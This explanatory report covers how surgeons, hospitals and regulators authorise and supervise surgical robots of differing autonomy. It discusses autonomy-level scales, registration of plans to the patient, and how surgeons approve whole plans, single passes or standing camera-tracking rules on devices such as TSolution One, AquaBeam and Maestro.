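# Human authorisation and supervision of autonomy in surgical robots

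## Surgical robots and the kinds of permission they work under

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. Surgeons use these machines to remove prostates, wombs and gallbladders through small cuts, and to shape bone for artificial knees. *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), a guide from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, reports that surgeons had carried out nearly 17 million robotic operations worldwide by the end of 2024, more than 2.68 million of them in that year.

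Most surgical robots do not act by themselves. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a US Food and Drug Administration page for patients and doctors, describes the usual machine as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. Some machines do carry out a step on their own once a surgeon has started them, and for those, what the surgeon agreed to beforehand matters a good deal.

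### Three designs

In teleoperation, the most common design, the robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. The best-known robot of this kind is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a set of controls while watching a three-dimensional picture from an endoscope, a camera inside the body. At the operating table, three or four mechanical arms hold the camera and the instruments. Software can shrink the surgeon's movements, so that a centimetre at the console becomes a few millimetres in the patient, and it filters out tremor, but it never chooses where the instruments go. *Image-guided surgery and medical robotics in the cranial area*, a 2007 review, points out that the scaling and filtering happen without any action by the surgeon.

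Other robots guide or limit a tool that the surgeon holds. The surgeon moves the arm by hand, and the robot restricts where the tool can go. The tool moves freely inside a defined space, but the arm resists or stops at the edge. Knee surgeons use robots like this to cut bone. The plan marks the bone to remove, the surgeon moves the cutter through it, and the robot keeps the cutter out of the rest.

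A third design carries out a planned task itself. The 2007 review calls such robots pre-programmable and describes the surgeon as supervising while the robot executes the plan. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 review, describes the roles more exactly. The surgeon selects a task and supplies the information it requires, and the robot then performs a preprogrammed action without continuous control from the surgeon. The robot cannot work out the parameters of a plan, so the surgeon still makes nearly all the decisions.

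Some research systems now learn from recordings of surgeons at work and choose each movement from what the camera shows at that moment. The surgeon then has no finished path to inspect in advance, which makes it harder to say what the surgeon's approval covers.

Engineers grade these differences on scales of autonomy, usually from 0 to 5. A single grade may not describe a whole robot, because autonomy usually belongs to particular tasks rather than to an entire operation, as *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* observes. For example, one robot can copy the surgeon's hand movements for the cutting and steer its own camera. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. In about 70% of them, the robot guided the endoscope while the surgeon operated.

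### From scan to finished cut

An operation in which a robot follows a plan has five stages. In a knee replacement, for example, the first is imaging, when the team takes a CT or MRI scan, or X-rays during the operation, though some systems don't use images. In planning, software turns the data into a model of the patient's knee, and the surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant, which determines where each cut will go. Registration matches the plan to the patient on the table, and execution is the cutting. In checking, the surgeon compares the result with the plan, either during the operation or on a later image.

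Registration matches the coordinates of the scan, which the plan uses, to those of the operating room, where the robot moves and the patient's leg lies at an angle the scanner didn't record. Everything the robot does afterwards depends on this match. Nebraska Blue's *Computer Assisted Musculoskeletal Surgical Navigation Orthopedic Procedure*, a policy page from an American health insurer, describes two ways to make it. The team can put pins or markers in the bone, or collect points on the bone's surface during the operation and fit them to the surface in the scan.

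When markers are used, the scan gives their positions as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and a tracked probe finds them in the room at y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The computer looks for one rotation R and one shift t that bring every R·xᵢ + t as close as possible to yᵢ, usually by minimising the sum of the squared distances. The rotation and the shift take three numbers each. A planned point p in the scan then corresponds to R·p + t on the patient. A tracking system follows the markers, so the plan moves with the leg if somebody bumps it.

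A rotational error in registration displaces points more the farther they are from the centre of the markers. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point ten centimetres away ends up about 1.7 millimetres out of place, and a robot that follows the plan accurately will cut in the wrong place. The plan looks the same on the screen whether or not the registration is correct, so a surgeon who accepts it is also trusting the registration, even if no one has checked it.

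Teleoperated surgery on soft tissue can skip most of this because the surgeon steers by a live picture and can see whether the bowel has moved since the scan.

### Why soft tissue is harder than bone

Six numbers are enough for a bone because it keeps its shape, but the bowel, liver and kidney slide as the patient breathes, stretch when an instrument pulls on them and change shape when cut. Each point may need its own correction, and the corrections go out of date while the robot is working, partly because of the robot's own actions. Bleeding can also hide the tissue surface from the camera.

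Better software has not yet solved this problem. *SurgAM* (2026), a paper on teaching robots which parts of the tissue they can act on, notes that even the best current systems often track markers or register the anatomy to a plan made before the operation. Both methods can fail when the tissue deforms unexpectedly.

Tumours are hard for robots to remove autonomously. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing part of a kidney, found only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional, tumour-like mass. All three avoided the most difficult phase, cutting through the tissue at the deep margin. In one, the robot peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad.

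*ArthroCut* (2026), which trains a robot to make the cuts for a knee replacement, reports that earlier work on autonomy focused largely on soft tissue and carried over poorly to rigid bone. Bone may have seemed less urgent, despite being a plausible place to start, because a preprogrammed path already works fairly well on it. *ArthroCut* has the robot build its cuts from short movements that a computer can verify, which is much more attractive when the material stays in place.

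### Where practice stands in late 2026

Surgeons control nearly all robotic surgery on patients. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed da Vinci systems on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year before, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) puts the use of the company's machines at more than 10,000 procedures a day in the third quarter. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that a surgeon using a da Vinci works the camera and instruments from the console and remains responsible for the procedure. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, also finds that surgeons are in charge of planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. Researchers are testing learned autonomy on tissue and animals. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins system called SRT-H completed a 17-task gallbladder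 procedure on eight gallbladders outside the body, and other robots have stitched bowel in pigs. None of the studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed involved a patient; 62% used physical models, and the rest used simulations or tissue outside the body. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) summarises discussions among researchers, surgeons and officials, who expect autonomy in medicine to arrive gradually, with people still at the centre of it.

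### Who permits what

Before a robot operates on a patient, a regulator, a hospital and a surgeon each give permission, and the patient consents. People call all four "approval", which causes a lot of confusion because they cover different things.

Marketing authorisation is the regulator's decision that a company may sell a device for a stated use. It does not fully determine how surgeons use the device. The FDA has cleared robotically-assisted devices for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and colectomy (removal of the womb, the prostate and the colon), which are commonly performed on people with cancer. It based those clearances on 30 days of follow-up, and it has not authorised any such device specifically to prevent or treat cancer. Surgeons still use the devices on cancer patients. The FDA warns them about the missing evidence on survival and recurrence, but it regulates devices and generally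 leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and their patients. It also does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training.

Hospitals largely decide whether a given surgeon may use a given robot. RCS England recommends that each hospital trust set up a governance group to do this. Under its scheme, a surgeon takes online courses, spends at least 30 hours on a simulator or in a practice laboratory with scores above 90%, and watches experienced colleagues. The surgeon then operates under a proctor, a surgeon who supervises and can take control at any point. New consultants need ten proctored cases, or five if they have completed a robotic fellowship. The surgeon then sends the governance group the completed forms and a letter from the proctor, and the group decides whether the surgeon may operate independently.

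This permission has limits similar to those on the permission a surgeon gives a robot, discussed later. It should be specific to the model of robot where the models differ. It may also need renewing after a break. The college suggests that a surgeon who has not operated robotically for more than 60 days should pass the simulator exercises again or have a colleague observe a case, though surgeons who do more than 50 cases a year are exempt. The college says these numbers are only indicative, because long-term evidence is sparse and nobody has yet validated a system for accrediting robotic surgeons.

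The college also points out that a proctor visiting Britain from Europe or the United States may advise the operating surgeon but cannot legally take over part of the operation if it runs into difficulty. The college thinks this puts the patient in "great jeopardy" and wants the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the UK, to offer visiting proctors temporary registration.

Nearly all of this training teaches surgeons to control a robot directly. Supervising a robot that moves by itself is a different skill and may be harder to learn, because robots could first take over the routine steps on which young surgeons build their confidence. Nordqvist argues that training programmes will have to teach supervision and preserve surgeons' ability to step in when the robot fails.

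The patient consents to the operation after hearing about its risks and the alternatives. The FDA advises patients to discuss both with their doctor, and to ask how much training and experience the surgeon has with the device. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot reconsider during the operation, so someone else has to judge whether the next step is still a good idea. The patient's consent and the surgeon's command to start cutting are separate permissions, and neither can replace the other. What patients should be told about a robot's autonomy remains unsettled. According to Nordqvist, a 2026 white paper on AI liability from SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons, calls for clearer standards on informed consent.

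The remaining permission is the surgeon's authorisation of a particular action on a particular patient. This report is mainly about that authorisation and how regulators treat it. The surgeon's authorisation can go wrong even when the other permissions are in order. A hospital may have a legally marketed robot, a well-trained surgeon and a patient who has agreed to everything, and the surgeon may still accept a plan that the computer has registered two millimetres off.

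In teleoperation, hardly anyone notices this permission, because the surgeon gives it by moving a hand and withdraws it by holding still. With a robot that limits a hand-held tool, the surgeon accepts the boundary in advance and then makes every movement inside it. Permission and movement happen at different times only when the robot carries out the task itself. The surgeon agrees to a cut based on the patient's condition at the start, but the robot may then move for many minutes, during which the leg may shift or the tissue may start to bleed.

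## How levels of autonomy are defined

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for machines that treat patients. SAE International, an engineering society, had already published levels of automation for cars on public roads, but medicine had nothing similar. The paper, a two-page editorial in *Science Robotics*, presented its levels as "one possible framework" for discussion. Much of the later work on autonomy in surgery starts from this proposal.

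### The six levels

For a surgical robot, the levels divide the work like this:

| Level | Who plans | Who decides | Who acts | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Steer every movement |
| 1: robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with guidance from the robot | Keep continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for one task | Specify and start the task, watch, step in if needed |
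| 3: conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Choose a strategy or approve the robot's choice |
| 4: high autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Supervise, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
| 5: full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Nothing |

At Levels 0 and 1, the surgeon has continuous control. A teleoperated robot that shrinks the surgeon's movements is still Level 0, because it only produces the movement the surgeon wanted. From Level 2 upwards, control is discrete, meaning the surgeon gives commands at separate moments and the robot moves in between. In Yang and colleagues' example, the surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches.

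A Level 3 robot also works out how to do the task. It offers several strategies, or picks one and waits for approval, and can then work "without close oversight". At Level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor. Level 5 means whole operations with no human needed, which the editorial places in the realm of science fiction. (On that point the group had an expert.)

Yang wanted the scale, which runs from 0 to 5, partly for regulators. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) reported his view that medicine needed a classification to get past the "regulatory, ethical and legal barriers" to more autonomous robots. According to the article, a formal class would make it easier to work out how much testing a robot needs, with more complex designs getting more.

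### Who sets the details of the task

In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues sorted the research literature by these levels. They thought the existing terms were ambiguous and perhaps too vague, so they also tightened the definitions.

One way to define levels of autonomy starts by distinguishing automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic machine is predictable and can adjust to small changes in conditions, but it fails when conditions change a lot. An autonomous machine can cope with a large change by making a new plan. On this view, a bone-cutting robot that follows the patient's leg when somebody bumps it is automatic. It would be autonomous if it found a cavity in the bone and replanned the cut.

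At Level 2, the surgeon supplies all the parameters of a task, which for stitching include where the needle enters and the length of each stitch. At Level 3, the robot extracts these parameters from the information available to it, plans the task, and updates the plan while working. A Level 4 robot combines several tasks into a whole intervention and replans when necessary, while a surgeon supervises and can take back control at any time.

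Attanasio and colleagues also widened Level 1. It includes robots that physically restrict the surgeon's hand, such as the Mako, which surgeons use for knee and hip replacements, as well as systems that only provide information, for example by outlining a tumour on the camera image or suggesting where to insert the instruments. For Level 2, they give the example of the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a high-pressure water jet. The surgeon marks the outline of the prostate on an ultrasound image, and the machine does the cutting.

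This is clearer than the editorial, though the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 is still thin. STAR, a research robot that stitches bowel, has a mode in which the surgeon traces a line and the robot calculates where each stitch goes. The review classifies it as Level 2 because the surgeon drew the line. It classifies another stitching system as Level 3, even though the surgeon also guides that robot, marking the region of interest by hand before the software calculates the stitches.

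### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, took a different route. Its technical report, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), came from a joint working group with the International Organization for Standardization that first met in 2011. It splits a task into four functions:

- monitoring the patient and the machine
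- generating options for what to do next
- selecting one of them
- executing it

A person, a machine or both together can perform each of the four functions. The report includes three example methods for turning these assignments into a grade: descriptive, binary and weighted. Even if no function is shared, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, more than six levels can distinguish. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes the six-level scale as a simplification of this function-by-function approach.

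The IEC document covers all medical electrical equipment, and its examples include a defibrillator and a radiotherapy machine as well as surgical robots. It recommends against using "automatic" to describe a degree of autonomy, because the word causes confusion. It also advises care with "autonomous", which strictly means having full autonomy. Attanasio and colleagues base their distinction on these two words, so anyone comparing the two documents has to check which meaning applies.

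The technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, and it cannot serve as the basis for a test procedure. Its drafters thought higher levels of autonomy in medical equipment were too new, and changing too fast, for a general standard.

### Grading a bone-milling robot

In the knee replacement described earlier, the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The robot's level depends on where the plan came from. If the surgeon chose the size and position of the implant, and the software only converted those choices into a cutting path, the robot is at Level 2. If the software proposed a plan for this patient and the surgeon accepted it, the robot is at Level 3.

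| | Surgeon draws up the plan | Software proposes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Surgeon watches the cutter, sensors track the bone | Surgeon watches the cutter, sensors track the bone |
| Generating options | Surgeon | Software |
| Selecting | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Executing | Robot | Robot |
| Level on the 2017 scale | 2 | 3 |

Only one function moves from the surgeon to the robot between the two columns. The robot may make the same cuts with the same tool, and the surgeon has the same things to watch for. In this case the surgeon has to watch as carefully at Level 3 as at Level 2, although the higher level and the editorial's phrase about close oversight both suggest that the robot needs less watching.

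Grading by function also makes the surgeon's authorisation easier to locate. It is part of selecting, which the surgeon does in both columns. The columns differ in how much the surgeon knows about the plan before accepting it. A surgeon who receives a finished proposal has to check the implant's position, which they would otherwise have considered when choosing it themselves.

### Robots on the US market up to 2023

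*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* provides the most useful count of real machines. The team searched two FDA databases for devices with marketing authorisations from 2015 onwards, and also searched a registry of device models. They ran their last search in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand and repeated the check on separate days. The team then reviewed 6,445 full reports and grouped 1,620 of them by machine, which left 49 robots. They assigned each robot the level of its most autonomous capability.

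| Level | Robots | Share of all robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 (100%) |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | none to count |
| All | 49 | 100% | 19 (39%) |

The three robots at Level 3 do different jobs. TSolution One, from the American company Think Surgical, mills bone for hip and knee implants. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, from Biobot, proposes a prostate biopsy plan that the surgeon can change, then positions the needle guide. The ARTAS iX, from Venus Concept, harvests hair follicles for transplants and adjusts when the patient moves.

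The more autonomous robots had clinical data more often, which is encouraging, but only seven robots were at Levels 2 and 3 combined. Of the 42 robots at Level 1, 29 had no clinical test data.

The review reports a trend towards greater autonomy, but its dates support this only weakly. Of the Level 3 robots, the FDA first cleared the Mona Lisa and the ARTAS in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015, and no new one appeared in the next eight years. The evidence for a trend is mostly three Level 2 robots, two from 2017 and one from 2023. Machine learning was rare. Two of the 49 robots had it according to their FDA documents, and three others had it according to their makers' websites but not their FDA summaries.

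Researchers still rely on these figures, which are now three years old. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, cites the 2015–2023 count to support its statement that most cleared robots have little autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, repeats the 86% and the 6%, and describes the robots at Level 3 as capable of tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation". The three robots that make up the 6% mill bone, guide biopsy needles and harvest hair, and none of them sutures.

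### The same robot at different levels

Reviewers disagree about even the simplest case, teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci. The 2017 editorial puts them at Level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, places most commercial systems there too. The FDA count puts teleoperated robots at Level 1 because it leaves out Level 0, following an international definition that requires a surgical robot to have some degree of autonomy.

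The border between Levels 1 and 2 is also hard to draw. Corindus makes a robot for steering wires and catheters through blood vessels, and it can rotate the wire by itself as the doctor pulls it back. Attanasio and colleagues discuss this movement under Level 1, as assistance, but *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* grades the company's CorPath GRX at Level 2 for its set of automated movements.

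Reviewers have given robots that mill bone to a plan the widest range of levels, four of the six available. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a 2024 review, lists an early milling robot called ROBODOC at Level 0 for its first hip replacements in 1992 and at Level 2 for knee replacements in 2000. It puts TSolution at Level 3, in agreement with the FDA count. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, calls milling bone to a plan validated by the surgeon "a level-4 action on tissue".

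Level 0 cannot be right for a robot that cuts by itself. Level 4 is hard to reconcile with the 2017 definition, which reserves it for robots that make medical decisions, because a robot following a validated plan makes none. *Surgery 4.0* seems to base its grade on who makes the cut and to give little weight to who decided on it. Level 2 or 3 is reasonable, depending on how much of the plan the software wrote.

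Versions of the scale also differ on how they treat approval. Suppose a robot selects the plan it rates as best and asks the surgeon to approve it. Yang and colleagues would grade this robot at Level 3, since their definition includes approving a strategy that the robot has selected. The FDA count's version of the scale puts it at Level 4 and reserves Level 3 for robots that propose various strategies for the surgeon to choose from or revise. The stricter version has some merit, because a surgeon who compares three plans learns something about the alternatives, which a surgeon shown only one plan may not.

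### What a single number leaves out

A level based on one task can mislead people about a robot's other tasks. The Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, is at Level 2 in the FDA count, and its listed features include automatic camera control. A hospital that knew only the level might assume the robot cuts or stitches by itself.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing autonomy along four dimensions because a single label hides such differences: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what its AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and which person sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. *The robotic PIANO* calls for more detail, with the maker declaring for each automated function the conditions in which it works, how it can fail, how control passes back to a person, and who may override it. This would help a surgeon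 about to authorise a cut much more than a level would, although it would take far longer to read.

A robot's level of autonomy does not measure its risk. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* acknowledges that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. It places a robot that harvests hair at Level 3 and the da Vinci, which surgeons use to remove cancerous prostates, at Level 1. The 2017 editorial similarly notes that Level 3 can mean very different things for a robot that helps somebody at home and for one that performs surgery.

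A robot can have a high level of autonomy and still perform poorly. Attanasio and colleagues describe a Level 4 experimental robot that felt for a tumour hidden in an artificial tissue model, cut it out and sealed the wound with glue, all without help from its operator. It successfully removed the tumour half the time.

More autonomy can raise or lower risk. IEC lists a lower overall risk among the reasons for adding autonomy to medical equipment, along with faster reactions and more consistent procedures. It also warns manufacturers that designers in aviation often added autonomy as a safety measure, and that it contributed to fatal accidents. This could happen in surgery, for example, if a surgeon who is only watching reacts more slowly than one already holding the controls. A regulator who required more testing at each higher level of autonomy would be acting sensibly on average, but could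 still badly misjudge the risk of individual machines.

### The case for keeping the scale

The main defence of the six levels is that people need a common vocabulary. Yang and colleagues argued that medical robots, unlike cars, face a practically limitless range of tasks, settings and risks, and that general categories were a first step towards handling it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, uses the levels as a shared frame of reference for robots that learn by trial and error. It adds separate measures of safety and performance because no single metric covers everything. A common scale also made it possible to sort 49 robots from different specialties into one table.

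This defence is convincing for broad statements. Nearly all the surgical robots on the US market in 2023 left the movements to the surgeon, whether they are called Level 0 or Level 1. The defence is much weaker for the few robots that act by themselves, where reviewers disagree by a level or two and the details of an authorisation matter most. Their grades are useful mainly when they come with a sentence on who made the plan and who is watching the robot.

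### Augmented dexterity

Some researchers would rather avoid the word "autonomy". In 2024 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart of Intuitive proposed the term "augmented dexterity" in *Science Robotics*. *STITCH* (2024), a paper on robotic suturing from Goldberg's laboratory, describes this as the robot controlling certain parts of an operation under close supervision by a surgeon, who is ready to take over "at a moment's notice". According to *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*, a summary from the Californian research institute CITRIS, the robot would lay a picture of its planned movements over the live image, and the surgeon would give final approval before it carried them out. HospiMedica's *Robots to Play Larger Role in Surgery Due to Recent AI Developments* (2024) reports that the surgeon could also modify the plan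 first.

*AGRO-SUVIDE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg and Guthart co-wrote, calls augmented dexterity "a palatable alternative" to supervised autonomy. "Supervised autonomy" usually covers any task that a robot performs while a person watches and can stop it, though Nagy and Haidegger use it as their name for Level 3. The new term is mainly easier to accept, because the division of work is much the same under either name. In the version with the overlaid picture, the robot generates and executes the plan, and the surgeon selects and monitors. The work is divided the same way for the milling robot whose software proposes the plan, which is at Level 3. The new term does add a clear duty to supervise closely, which the 2017 definition of Level 3 lacks.

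Guthart was Intuitive's chief executive when the article appeared. The article's abstract, which SurgRob's *Article intro* (2024) reprints, presents three da Vinci models as "taking the first steps" towards augmented dexterity. Intuitive sells surgeon-controlled robots, so it has good commercial reasons to prefer the phrase "augmented dexterity", which implies that the robot improves the surgeon's skill. The phrase may still be a fair description, but it does not specify who performs each function.

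In Jin and colleagues' 2026 paper, a robot removes pieces of foam rubber from a sticky gel, as a stand-in for clearing dead tissue from a wound. AI agents work out the movements from one recording of an expert. A software monitor then checks whether each movement has succeeded and decides whether to go on or try again. Jin and colleagues present this as augmented dexterity too, although software now does part of the monitoring and chooses the next step.

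## How a surgeon signs off what the robot will do

A surgeon can approve a whole plan before the robot starts, approve each step as the robot proposes it, or give standing permission for a class of low-risk movements, such as pointing the camera.

| | Whole plan | Each step | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the surgeon sees | The finished plan, on a scan or model of the patient | The next proposed movement, over the live picture | The live picture and the robot's status |
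| What the surgeon approves | Everything in the plan | That one movement | A kind of movement, within limits |
| What the robot may then do | Carry out the plan to the end | Make the movement, then wait | Move whenever the rule applies |
| What ends the permission | Completion, a stop command, a fault, or movement of the patient that spoils the registration | Completion of the step, or a stop command | The surgeon switches it off or takes over, or a fault occurs |

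Surgeons approve a plan before a robot mills bone or cuts the prostate with a water jet, and they give some robotic camera holders standing permission to move. Robots that need approval for each step are mostly research systems.

### One approval for a whole plan

ROBODOC, an early milling robot, followed a plan that the surgeon had approved in advance. Its successor, the TSolution One, does the same. It consists of a planning workstation and a robotic arm with a cutter. In a hip replacement, it shapes the canal in the thigh bone and the socket in the pelvis, which surgeons otherwise shape with hand tools.

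The surgeon plans the operation on a model of the bone made from a CT scan. The surgeon sees and approves the implant's position in that model, but the arm follows a file of machine instructions. The FDA's (2017) clearance summary for the hip version lists a "high level operative plan" and "control file instructions" as separate items. No surgeon reads the control file, so approving the plan also means trusting the software that turns it into movements.

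Registration comes next. Early ROBODOC patients needed a small extra operation before the scan to put locating pins in the bone. The TSolution One needs no pins. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a consultancy's summary of the US record, describes how the surgeon registers the bone by touching points on its surface with a probe that goes through the skin. The FDA cleared this knee version in October 2019, according to the letter Innolitics reproduces.

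Fitting points to a surface is harder than matching markers because the computer must work out which spot on the scanned bone the probe touched, and it can get this wrong. The shaft of the thigh bone, for example, is nearly a cylinder, so if the surgeon touched only the shaft, the model could slide along it or rotate around it and still fit well.

A small average distance between the points and the surface is weak evidence that the registration is right. To check the registration, the surgeon can touch recognisable parts of the bone that the computer did not use in the fit, and see whether the probe appears in the same place on the model. If it doesn't, the surgeon has to collect the points again before milling.

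The surgeon then gives the start command, and the arm mills the bone by itself. Innolitics lists a pendant, a hand-held control, with a mechanical stop button among the features of the knee system. A pause need not undo any of the earlier work. If the bone has stayed still, the plan and the registration are as good as they were, and the robot can continue from where it stopped. (How long a pause can last before the surgeon should look again is a separate problem.)

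If the bone moves, it keeps its shape, so the plan is still good, but the registration is wrong. ROBODOC stopped cutting when a sensor detected that the bone had shifted, and the surgeon had to register it again. Touching the surface again partway through cutting is awkward because the cutter may have removed some of it. The knee version of the TSolution One uses "bone motion recovery markers" to deal with this.

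Markers like these work because they move with the bone. Suppose the surgeon records the positions of three markers before milling, then records them again after the leg slips. The computer calculates the rotation Q and shift s that carry the old positions to the new ones. A planned point p that the first registration placed at R·p + t now belongs at Q(R·p + t) + s. This is quick, but it keeps any mistake in the first registration, because the markers show only how the bone has moved since. The surgeon should verify the result on the bone again before restarting.

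The FDA's summary of the hip version covers the scan, the plan and the registration, but it does not describe how the surgeon confirms the plan, pauses the robot or restarts it. It reports only tests of the software and instruments. Public records often have gaps like this. Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), examined ten other surgical robots on the market and found too little detail about how they work. They want makers to explain how each system interacts with its user.

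### Marking the prostate on a live image

Aquablation is the removal of prostate tissue with the AquaBeam's water jet. It treats benign enlargement, which blocks the flow of urine. Under the device's instructions, it must not be used on patients with known or suspected prostate cancer. The surgeon plans the treatment in the operating room on a live ultrasound image, instead of days earlier on a scan.

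Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, which reproduces the FDA's 2017 decision summary, describes the procedure. The surgeon inserts the handpiece through the urethra, and an ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate. Two arms fixed to the bed rails hold the handpiece and the probe. On the screen, the surgeon finds the outer capsule of the prostate, the neck of the bladder and the verumontanum, a small ridge where the ejaculatory ducts open. The surgeon then chooses the angles the water jet will sweep through and how deep it will cut. The software turns these choices into a treatment profile and sends it to the console.

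The surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the jet. A motor moves the nozzle through the profile while the screen shows the cut's progress and a small camera in the handpiece gives a direct view. For this type of device, the FDA requires surgeons' training to cover how to override or stop the cutting.

The surgeon has less to take on trust than with the TSolution One, because the same ultrasound view is used to plan the cut and to watch it, so the surgeon can see if the prostate no longer lines up with the marks. The software still needs a registration step to locate the nozzle in the ultrasound image. The prostate, unlike bone, also changes shape as the jet removes tissue, while the marks still show the gland as it was before the first cut.

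The surgeon therefore decides what the device does next after each pass. According to the FDA (2024) clearance summary for the HYDROS, a newer model from the same company, the surgeon can start an additional pass or end the procedure. This is a limited form of step-by-step approval in which each step is a whole pass.

In the trial behind the 2017 decision, surgeons treated 116 men with the AquaBeam and 65 with the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes the tissue by hand through the urethra. Cutting took an average of 3.9 minutes with the jet and 27.4 minutes by hand, but the whole procedures took about the same time, 33 and 36 minutes. With the AquaBeam, most of the surgeon's work came before the cut, when a mistake in the marks is still harmless.

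By three months, 25% of the AquaBeam group had had a complication that counted towards the trial's safety measure, against 40% of the other group. Most of the difference came from ejaculation problems. Symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. This is good evidence that a robot can safely carry out an approved plan on soft tissue, at least in prostates of 30 to 80 grams, the sizes included in the trial. It is weaker evidence about the approval itself, because the trial did not measure how often surgeons corrected a plan or stopped the jet.

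The HYDROS also changed who can authorise the cut, and how. On the AquaBeam, the surgeon and the support staff share one monitor, and the surgeon authorises treatment with a "+" button on the motor unit. That unit also has buttons for raising and lowering the pump's power, so the same "+" button appears to raise the power too. The HYDROS has one touchscreen for the surgeon, inside the sterile area, and another that support staff can use, but treatment can be authorised only on the surgeon's screen.

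Another change is an optional function called FirstAssist AI, which supplies the nozzle's position and the capsule's boundary in the cross-section. In the lengthwise view, it places four landmarks: the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment. The surgeon can move these landmarks. With the function on, the surgeon reviews marks that someone else once had to make, and can easily review them too quickly.

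The AquaBeam, which uses the older arrangement, is still on the market. The surgeon sets its parameters on a planning unit before the operation, and the FDA (2026) cleared the system again in June 2026 with unchanged technology.

### Approving each step

With step-by-step approval, the robot shows its next movement, makes it if the surgeon accepts, and then waits. Goldberg and Guthart's augmented dexterity would work this way if the robot's overlay showed one short movement at a time. The main advantage is that the surgeon could judge each movement against the tissue as it looks now.

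A surgeon has to be able to understand the robot's proposal to approve it. Many learned systems output a stream of motor positions, which a surgeon couldn't meaningfully approve. *ArthroCut* comes closer to a usable format because its model writes commands in a small vocabulary: move to a position, align with a plane, cut. The model is autonomous, however, and doesn't need a surgeon to accept each step. The software also blocks commands that make no sense, such as a cut before a valid alignment.

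A surgeon could approve commands like these one by one. A knee replacement needs six cuts in *ArthroCut*'s scheme, so the surgeon would give six approvals, or 18 if moving, aligning and cutting each needed its own. The surgeon can check a proposed command such as "Align with the end of the thigh bone" against the tracked position of the saw. The most useful time to ask for approval is after the saw is aligned and before it cuts.

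Approving the robot's work in smaller steps gives the surgeon more chances to catch a mistake, but it also slows the operation and demands constant attention. If a robot needed approval for every centimetre of a stitch, most surgeons would probably rather sew it themselves. Each step also has to end where the robot can wait safely. It can pause with a saw beside a bone, but it should not have to wait for approval with a needle halfway through the bowel wall.

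### Standing permission to move the camera

The Maestro, from the French company Moon Surgical, is a two-armed robot that stands beside the patient. One arm holds the laparoscope, the camera inside the abdomen, and the other holds tissue out of the way. The surgeon operates by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments. *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a paper on gallbladder removal with the Maestro, notes that the surgeon does all the dissection manually.

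In its basic mode, an arm moves only when the surgeon pushes the instrument it holds, and it stays where the surgeon leaves it. An optional function called ScoPilot adds some autonomy by finding the instruments in the camera picture and, on the surgeon's command, moving the camera to follow the tip of the chosen one. The FDA cleared ScoPilot in March 2025 (FDA, 2025).

A surgeon who turns on ScoPilot approves a rule, "follow this tool", without seeing the individual camera movements in advance. The robot may then move the camera as often as the rule requires, within limits on speed, acceleration and force. *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System* (Azagury, Leclerc and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surgeon can adjust or override the camera at any time. A fault also ends the permission, because the brakes lock the arm.

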